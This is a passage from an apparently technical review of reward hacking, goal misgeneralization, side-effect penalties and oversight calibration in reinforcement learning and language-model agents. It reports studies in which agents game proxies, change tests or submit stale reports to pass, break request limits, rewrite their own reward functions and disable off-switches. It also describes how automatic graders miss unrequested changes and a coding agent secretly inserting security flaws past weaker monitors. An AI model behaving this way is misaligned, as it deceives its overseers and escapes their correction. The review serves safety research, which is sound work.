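In the traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Rewarding speed is sensible if people are driving. *Correlated Proxies* simulated a standard model of human driving and found a clear correlation between higher speeds and shorter journeys.

The two can differ. Suppose ten cars each have one kilometre to go, and one of them is an automated car waiting to join the motorway.

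1. If the automated car merges, all ten slow to 15 metres per second. The average speed is 15, and every journey takes about 67 seconds.
2. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. While they are driving, the average speed of the ten cars is 18, so the proxy favours stopping.
3. If the automated car waits for ten minutes and then drives its kilometre in 50 seconds, its journey takes 650 seconds. The average journey for the ten cars is now 110 seconds.

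The proxy, average speed, has improved by a fifth, but the average journey takes about 65 per cent longer. A stationary car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

The larger networks that Pan and colleagues trained held automated cars still so that the human drivers could go faster, whereas the smaller networks let the cars merge. A developer who tested a small network and then installed a larger one would have seen good proxy scores both in the test and after the upgrade, and would have discovered the problem only by measuring journey times.

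Keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour helps. In the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, *Correlated Proxies* found that training on the proxy alone produced less true reward than the starting policy, while adding a penalty for departing from that policy's usual situations and actions produced more. But Liu and colleagues point out that the researchers set the penalty's strength by checking the true reward, which developers cannot do in practice. Liu and colleagues chose their own settings by worst-case performance. They also found that the earlier method still sent agents into situations that the starting policy never visited, because the network that measured the departure had too little training.

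### Whether greater capability makes things worse

More capable systems do not always diverge further from what people want. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database program, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping results separately, and the hidden tests did both in one query.

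Almost every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

The different kinds of agent may explain the contrast with Pan's results. A traffic controller learns only from its reward, so any extra ability goes into raising that reward. A coding agent also reads a description of what the user wants, and a stronger model may understand it better. The gap is an imperfect measure of reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues count all of it as hacking, but a program can also fail the hidden tests because the agent was bad at fitting its parts together. Hacking is clearer in some cases, such as one in which an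 agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

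The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random positions, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This failure can be hard to see in success rates. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

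In every training level, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the agent could not have learned which goal was correct from more training on those levels. Reading the reward function would have revealed no mistake, and the agent would have performed well in tests on levels like those in training.

A small amount of the right variation in training can correct the goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level and learned to find them anywhere. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end.

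### Searching for the revealing cases

Engineers can add such cases by hand only if they know which coincidence to break. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to find the cases automatically. In their main example, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The mouse may therefore learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

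Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is not in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α points on average. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes, the mouse loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training accepts any policy within ε points of the best one, this mouse meets that standard whenever α is no greater than ε.

The alternative is to train against the worst case. An agent's regret in a maze is the best possible expected score minus the agent's own expected score. An adversary, another part of the training program, selects mazes with high regret for the agent to practise on. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret when the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps selecting such mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

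The mouse can see the whole maze, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every maze. In theory, training that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore guarantees that the mouse's regret is at most ε in any maze, and at most ε on average over any mixture of mazes.

In practice, the regret-based methods did not achieve the full guarantee, but they improved on standard training with randomly chosen mazes. Standard training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes had cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods worked when the share was 1 per cent, and some worked below that. They failed when such mazes were so rare that the adversary could not find enough of them.

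Regret was also hard to estimate. In a harder game, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the program had to estimate the best possible score from the mouse's past results. Good scores were rare in the revealing mazes, so the estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The most reliable version calculated the best score exactly, using an algorithm written for each game. Engineers would not usually have such an algorithm for a real task.

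The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases it finds, so it is a poor remedy for incomplete objectives. If it were used to search the hospital for situations in which the delivery robot received less reward than it could, a blocked exit would never cause a situation to be selected, because the reward doesn't penalize blocking exits.

### A robot that hides the dirt

Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that covers messes so that it can no longer see them. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a robot could do this. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that look clean, including any under rugs. The true reward counts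 only dirt that reaches the bin.

A robot that learned from the sensor scored 23 out of 24 on it, after covering two patches of dirt and putting none in the bin. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt and again if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. This robot also scored 23, but it covered nothing and put two of the four patches in the bin.

In this small world, the penalised events account for the whole difference between the sensor and the truth. Let *P* be the increase in the sensor score, *T* the number of patches delivered and *C* the number of penalised events. Then

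*P* = *T* + *C*.

Each patch that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession. Every such patch adds 1 to *P*. It also adds 1 to *T* if the robot delivered it to the bin, or 1 to *C* if not. If engineers could prevent *C* from exceeding some number *K*, the robot would always deliver at least *P* − *K* patches. Osei proved this but did not train a robot with such a limit.

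The experiment is weaker evidence for the penalty itself. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and also learned from recordings of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote these recordings, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The recordings may therefore account for much of the improvement.

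Some of the results are also inconsistent. Osei writes that the improved robot abandoned no dirt, but reports *C* = 1 and no covering, so the robot must have ended the run holding a patch. The first robot's sensor score should have risen from 20 to 23, but Osei reports an increase of 2.

Even if the penalty worked perfectly, Osei could write it only because the ways to cheat were already known. The designer of a real machine cannot count on knowing them in advance.

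### When breaking a rule earns more

A reward can measure useful work accurately and still encourage an agent to do that work in a forbidden way. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied this with a small language model of four billion parameters. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limited the number of requests, but the simulator did not enforce the limit, so the agent could finish more work and earn more reward by exceeding it.

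Before using a task, Shen checked that a reference solution could complete it within the rules, so that the agent always had an acceptable option. Shen also checked that a forbidden solution could earn more than any permitted one. To prove this, Shen calculated an upper limit on the reward available within the rules and ran a forbidden solution that exceeded it. A violation counted as profitable only if its reward was above that limit.

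The agent trained on the task reward became better at the work and much more likely to break the rule. Another version of the agent received a penalty of 1 during training for any run in which it broke the rule. The table gives results for 48 runs of each agent under each allowance, with work scored from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
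| Runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average work, low request limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work, high request limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who looked only at the amount of work done would have preferred the agent in the middle column. That agent was better and broke no rules when the limit was high, but when the limit was low, it did more work mainly by making prohibited requests.

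Another task rewarded the agent for test reports on software it was supposed to repair. It could raise its score by changing the tests or submitting an out-of-date report. Training increased the number of runs with a violation from 1 of 48 to all 48. Even when the agent had wider permissions, its average amount of actual repair fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

Shen also mixed the conflicting tasks with ordinary ones, which delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them. After equal amounts of training, these violations occurred in 18.8 per cent of runs in the computing task when a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, and in 81.3 per cent when all of them did. With further training, the rate in the one-quarter condition rose to 97.9 per cent.

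The penalty can make obedience the best strategy if it is larger than the most an agent can gain by breaking a rule. Its effect also carried over to some new tasks. In one set, the rules about approvals and evidence changed partway through the task. The agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1 per cent of runs, compared with 53.1 per cent for the agent trained on task reward alone and about 67 per cent for the original model.

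Adding the penalty late was less effective. Shen took an agent that had already trained on the task reward and continued its training with the penalty. In the computing task, 34 of 48 runs contained a violation, compared with 44 after further training without the penalty. Each comparison used one trained agent of each type, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if Shen repeated the training. Shen suspects that more capable models may learn subtler violations, but has not tested this.

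### What automatic graders miss

A penalty works only if the grading program can detect the violation. This was easy in Shen's simulator, which kept a complete history of each run. Existing graders can miss violations, as Abrich showed by giving altered solutions to the AppWorld and WorkArena graders. A separate check established what each altered run had done, and the table counts a false pass only where that check confirmed the error.

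| Introduced error | AppWorld runs graded | Confirmed false passes | WorkArena runs graded | Confirmed false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing work or wrong value | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The six AppWorld cases were three versions each of two tasks. One was the restaurant bill, and in the other the altered run added a song to a queue twice. The grader accepted 33 more runs with a repeated action, but Abrich did not count these because the repetition added no records. Nine WorkArena runs with a missing entry also passed, but the omission was harmless because the form already contained the right value.

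WorkArena includes a script in the web page meant to catch unrequested changes, which sets a warning flag when someone alters a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the grader can read it.

Checking the form after every entry fixed only part of the problem. In a test of 12 fields, the grader caught every unrequested entry made at the start but missed all eight made in text and reference fields just before submission, because the script detected those changes only when the user left the field. A repaired version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered forms and accepted all 12 correct ones.

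Abrich wrote the errors after reading the graders' code, so the contrast in the table does not mean that graders in general miss only unrequested changes. The 36 WorkArena runs also exclude another 48 planned pairs of altered and correct runs that gave no clear result, often because a field was hidden or locked.

Agents sometimes make one of these mistakes unprompted. In AppWorld's published trials, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same request more than once, although not every repetition created a new record. All 29 failed their tasks, and none of the 89 successful runs repeated a request. Abrich did not train an agent on either grader, so nobody yet knows whether training would make such mistakes more common.

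### From a simulator to a failure rate

Simulators make it easier to isolate a cause than accident investigations usually do, because researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In the CoinRun experiment, they moved the coin. In Shen's paired tasks, they changed the number of permitted requests but kept the jobs, tools and scoring identical. A consistent difference in behaviour must then come from that change or from chance.

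A system's overall failure rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. If the system spends a fraction *pᵢ* of its runs in situation *i* and fails there with probability *fᵢ*, the overall rate is the sum of *pᵢ* × *fᵢ* over all situations. Researchers can estimate *fᵢ* for the situations they build if the simulator is realistic, but they cannot estimate *pᵢ* from these experiments because they deliberately choose situations that expose the fault. The CoinRun agent missed about 41 per cent of the moved coins. If the coin moved in one level in a thousand, and the agent never missed it otherwise, the overall rate would be about 0.04 per cent.

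*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about experiments on language models, including one in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of trials, and further training against cheating did not eliminate this. The review finds the result striking but warns that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally. The low percentage is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial model would do the same.

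The small number of runs is another obstacle. Shen's penalised agent committed no profitable violations in 48 runs of the computing task. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is far above the one in a billion allowed for critical subsystems. Engineers could run a simulator far more often, but it would still produce only the situations its programmers had included.

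People also write the true reward in a simulator. In the traffic task, it includes journey time, acceleration and the distance between cars, but not noise for people living beside the road. If a policy made the road much louder, neither the proxy nor the true reward would measure the increase.

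## Experiments on agents trained to avoid side effects

Engineers cannot penalise a harm they have not thought of, but they may be able to train an agent to avoid changes its task does not require. Amodei and colleagues suggested that such training might transfer between tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Most attempts use an impact penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of them:

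*R*(*s*) = *R*_task(*s*) − λ × *d*(*s*, *b*).

Here *s* is the current state of the world, and *b* is the baseline state from which the penalty measures change. The deviation *d* is the size of that change, and the weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses for it.

Suppose the hospital robot's route A has an average deviation of 0.5 and route B has none. Route A is worth 80 − 0.5λ to the robot and route B is worth 79, so any weight λ above 2 makes it take route B. The engineers do not need to know how much a blocked exit would harm the hospital, or even that the corridor has an exit, but they must choose a baseline, a way to measure deviation and a weight, and they can get any of these wrong.

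### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested it in a grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along the belt and a customer eats it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three deviation measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eaten sushi counts as a change. The researchers call this interference. A hospital robot with this baseline might try to stop nurses from using up supplies.

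The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But the agent may have a reason to undo its own work. In another test, a vase moves along a belt and breaks at the end unless the agent takes it off. The agent earns 50 points for doing so, but because the vase is broken in the baseline, it then receives a penalty at every step for the intact vase. Agents learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. Researchers call this offsetting. The hospital robot could similarly deliver the medicine, collect its 100 points and carry the medicine back to the pharmacy.

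*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. The agent incurs a penalty for a change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the vase breaking. The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, with the agent inactive afterward in both, and to base the penalty on the difference.

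The repaired version discourages some useful behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the breakage as soon as the door opens, so the agent is penalised then, whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase has become the default, so it has no reason to close the door.

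Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action, but closing the door reverses something the agent did only on the way to its goal, while putting the vase back defeats the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline distinguishes between the two. They suggest that a causal model of the task might do so by identifying which changes result from completing the task, but only if the task has a definite goal state.

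### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) also proposed a way to measure deviation. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 if the agent can never reach *y* from *x*. Otherwise, it starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed proportion, such as 1 per cent, for each step the agent must take.

An older measure is 1 − *R*(*s*, *b*), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every state the agent might want to reach:

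*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *y*) − *R*(*s*, *y*), 0),

where the sum is over all *N* states *y*. If the agent could reach all of 100 states from the baseline and an action permanently cuts off 20 of them, the deviation is 0.2, ignoring travel time. An action that cuts off 60 has a deviation of 0.6.

The training program works as follows:

1. It starts by assuming that the agent can reach each state only from that state itself.
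2. When the agent moves from *x* to *y*, the program records that any state leading to *x* also leads to everything within reach of *y*, and stores the shortest path.
3. A simulator works out the baseline state.
4. The program calculates the deviation and subtracts the weighted penalty from the task reward, and the agent learns from the result.

In one test, a box blocked the agent's way. The shorter route pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushed it to a place from which the agent could still move it. Both pushes were strictly irreversible, because the agent could not return both the box and itself to their starting positions. The older measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalized the push into the corner more than the other push, and the agent took the longer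 route.

The table shows how relative reachability did with each baseline, counting longer journeys as harder.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Keep the vase off the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Keep the box movable | Passed | Passed | Passed |

These results show how well the penalty can work when its weight is suitable. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each test and kept the one with the best hidden score for true performance. A real developer would have to choose a weight without that score.

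### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure deviation by how much an action changes the agent's ability to do other things. Broken factory equipment makes many tasks harder, probably including the one the designers would have specified if they had thought more carefully.

The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other possible tasks. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could expect to earn under auxiliary reward *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that task. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent receives

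*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

For example, suppose the agent could earn 10 under one auxiliary reward and 6 under another after doing nothing, but 4 and 7 after breaking a machine. The absolute changes add up to 7, and dividing by 16 gives a deviation of about 0.44.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. If an agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch increases its ability to earn every auxiliary reward. A penalty on losses alone would permit the agent to disable the switch, which would make it harder to correct.

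Each auxiliary reward gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. After each action, the agent updated its estimates of how much it could obtain of each auxiliary reward and of the penalised task reward. Five random rewards were enough to keep the box out of the corner, although none of them described the side effects in the tests. Turner and colleagues infer that the ability to do one task is usually correlated with the ability to do others.

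The experiments compared several agents on five tests. Two were the box and conveyor belt tests, and the other three required the agent to avoid bumping into a person, leave its off-switch working, and let a moving pallet reach a worker.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
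| Attainable utility, no look-ahead | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, nine-step look-ahead | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison is more informative about baselines than about the two deviation measures. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The agent that passed all five used a perfect model of its world to look ahead. Without such a model, the agent disabled its off-switch, because the benefit of doing so came a step too late for the penalty to include it fully.

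The agent never finished the task when the weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The deviation for finishing was therefore exactly 1, so finishing earned the agent 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test than grid worlds with a few dozen states, which are very different from settings such as hospitals. It turns Conway's Game of Life into a video game. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread a long way. SafeLife adds an agent that earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The agent earns nothing for green patterns, and it can damage a changing pattern just by standing next to it.

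The game has billions of states, too many to assign each one a random value. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary reward, which they produced automatically:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps.
2. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.
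3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each position.
4. The agent then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that amount. The weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Training varied slightly on the harder tasks. The table compares these agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with how they would have developed on their own.

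| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised level |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalised level | 39% |

The improvement is impressive because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but it was also uneven. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, though agents earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells change on their own, this penalty usually left the agent wandering about and earning no reward.

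Some of the findings remain unexplained. More auxiliary rewards had helped in the small grid worlds, but in SafeLife, agents trained with four or eight did worse than agents trained with one. Side effects also tended to increase as the researchers trained agents on more levels, although even the worst settings beat training without a penalty. In the main comparison, they tested agents on the training levels. The researchers warn developers not to rely blindly on a side-effect penalty, even a well-tested one.

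### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 study derives a penalty from a simple reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A broken vase matters because nobody can then ask for flowers in it. Let *Nᵢ*(*s*) be the number of steps the agent would need to complete future task *i* from state *s*, and let γ be a number slightly below 1. When the current task ends, the agent receives an extra reward of

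β × the average of γ^*Nᵢ*(*s*) over all future tasks,

where β is the weight. A task that has become impossible contributes nothing. The agent receives a small share of this reward at earlier steps too, to represent the chance that the current task will end there. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely.

This version encourages interference, because the agent can preserve future tasks involving sushi by taking the dish from the customer. The researchers therefore compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed the inaction baseline *b*, and replace *Nᵢ*(*s*) with the larger of *Nᵢ*(*s*) and *Nᵢ*(*b*). If a task would have been impossible had the agent done nothing, the agent earns no credit for keeping it possible.

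The change also allows a short proof that the extra reward never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline. Because γ is below 1, the reward for task *i* can never exceed γ^*Nᵢ*(*b*), which is what the agent would receive by doing nothing. The proof covers only deterministic worlds, where the same actions always have the same results. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will walk in and break the vase, the agent should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and only a simulator can rerun events with the same random outcomes.

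The researchers chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task, so they did not need a hidden score. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode. In the last two tests, the agent may trap boxes while collecting coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
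| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation worked perfectly until it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The approximation, which uses a neural network to estimate distances, could run on that puzzle, but the agent using it trapped about one box per episode.

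Because this method uses the inaction baseline, it permits both useful and harmful offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing the harmful kind through the task reward, for instance by giving reward for as long as the vase is safe instead of once for moving it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh later side effects. It would also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and many tasks have no finished state to reward.

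### Limiting lost performance and considering other people

A different approach is to learn which effects are bad and limit how much task performance the agent may lose by avoiding them. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) prioritize the task over avoiding side effects. The agent works out the best it could do at the task, then picks the least harmful policy whose performance is within a set amount of that best, called the slack.

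The hospital robot can earn at most 80. With a slack of 1, it may choose any policy worth at least 79, so it can take route B. If building work made route B two seconds slower, that route would be worth 77 and the robot would go back to route A, however much harm a blocked exit might do. The slack guarantees the robot's performance but not the safety of the people around it. A certifier would normally want the robot to meet a limit on harm before it tries to save time.

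The robot must also learn that blocking an exit is harmful, either from people's feedback or by exploring. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that the method reduced side effects, but that different kinds of feedback biased what the agent recognised as a side effect in different ways. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* adds the option of changing the surroundings, which in the hospital could mean putting a barrier in front of the exit. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the slack method to agents working together. In two test settings, the agents reduced side effects more when they coordinated.

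Relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all measure change by what the agent itself can still do, which may be the wrong measure for a hospital. If a robot stops in front of an emergency exit, the people who need the exit can't use it, but these methods might register almost no deviation because the robot can drive away a minute later with all its abilities intact.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the reward. When the agent finishes in state *s*, it receives

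α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × the expected value of *s* to others.

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. The expected value is an average over guesses about what others may want to do, so the designers do not need to know exactly who will come along.

In one experiment, two agents had to use the same key to make a box. The first agent learned while sharing the space with the second, which followed fixed rules, so the researchers counted the second agent's rewards as they arrived. With α₁, the weight on its own rewards, set to 1, a selfish first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever α₂, the weight on the second agent's rewards, was above 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first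 agent let the second go first, which lowered its own score by 8 more points and raised the second's by 8.

The agent's behaviour depends on whose interests the designers include and how heavily they weight them. In another example, an agent took a shortcut through a neighbour's garden when the neighbour's interests had a weight of 0 and walked around it when the weight was 1. At 10, it spent 50 points building a fence to keep a third agent out. Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to realistically estimate what others value, or how to compare one person's gains with another's. They also note that an agent might avoid finishing if finishing brings a penalty.

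Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith later extended the idea to what other people know, in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). A robot that moves a fire extinguisher out of its way breaks nothing, but a nurse who thinks the extinguisher is still in its old place may lose time in a fire.

### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the penalty's weight, λ, change while the system is working. At each step, the system considers several actions, including a cautious default. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple programs, scores every action. The penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for the default. The system chooses the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where *U* is its own estimate of the action's usefulness.

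It then learns how much harm the action did, as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss the operator will accept, and η controls how fast the weight changes. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005.

Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ* a weight high enough that the system always chooses the default. Provided that λ₀ is no more than λ* + η, the average loss over the first *n* steps is at most

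α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*.

The proof needs no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them:

1. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals α plus the total change in the weight divided by η*n*.
2. Once the weight reaches λ*, the system chooses the default, which does no harm, so the weight stops rising.
3. A single update can raise the weight by at most η, so it never exceeds λ* + η. Putting this limit into the first step gives the bound.

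The proof assumes that the default is harmless in every situation and that the system observes its losses. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, or no weight would be high enough. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the default, λ* is large and the guarantee takes longer to become useful. Overman and Bayati prove similar bounds for losses that arrive late or with random errors.

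The experiment tested the method on 300 programming tasks, using a coding agent that had been secretly told to include security flaws in some of its work. Ten weaker models reviewed the code. The default was the agent's least thorough attempt, for which it was never told to include a flaw.

| Setting | Flawed code accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
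| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but safety greatly reduced the number of tasks solved. At the 5 per cent target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more tasks than it would have by always choosing the default. Results were better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15 per cent, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without a penalty, and its score was about the same.

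### Whether these methods could support certification

Overman and Bayati's guarantee resembles what a certifier needs because it limits a failure rate, but the limit is far looser than aviation requires. If λ* − λ₀ is 1 and η is 0.1, the extra term in the bound is 11/*n*, which takes 11 billion steps to fall to one in a billion. The weight also falls after every harmless action, so the system gradually takes more risks until something goes wrong. This is reasonable for small, frequent errors that people can correct, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

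Impact penalties also assume a harmless default, which is hard to find for machines that cannot safely do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would spill it anyway. Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

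Experts could write a safe driving policy and use it as the baseline, although Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and is not always possible. Marklund and colleagues describe a proposal by Kosoy to use an agent that always hands decisions to a human. This would suit a system that can wait for an answer, but a driverless car has nobody to hand decisions to.

A certifier would also ask how the engineers chose the weight. Lindner and colleagues describe a common procedure of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The hospital robot shows how a step down can take an agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Suppose that moving the medicine counts as a deviation of 1 on either route, in addition to the 0.5 for route A. With the original journey times, any weight between 2 and 79 makes the robot deliver by route B. If building work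 makes route B 45 seconds slower, the robot takes route A at any weight below about 53 and stays in the pharmacy above that. No weight makes it deliver safely, even if a blocked exit would be a disaster.

Weighting the penalty too heavily is also a problem outside grid worlds. *RLVP* (2026) tested an extreme case by training an agent on a penalty with no reward for the task. The agent's success rate fell to zero in every run.

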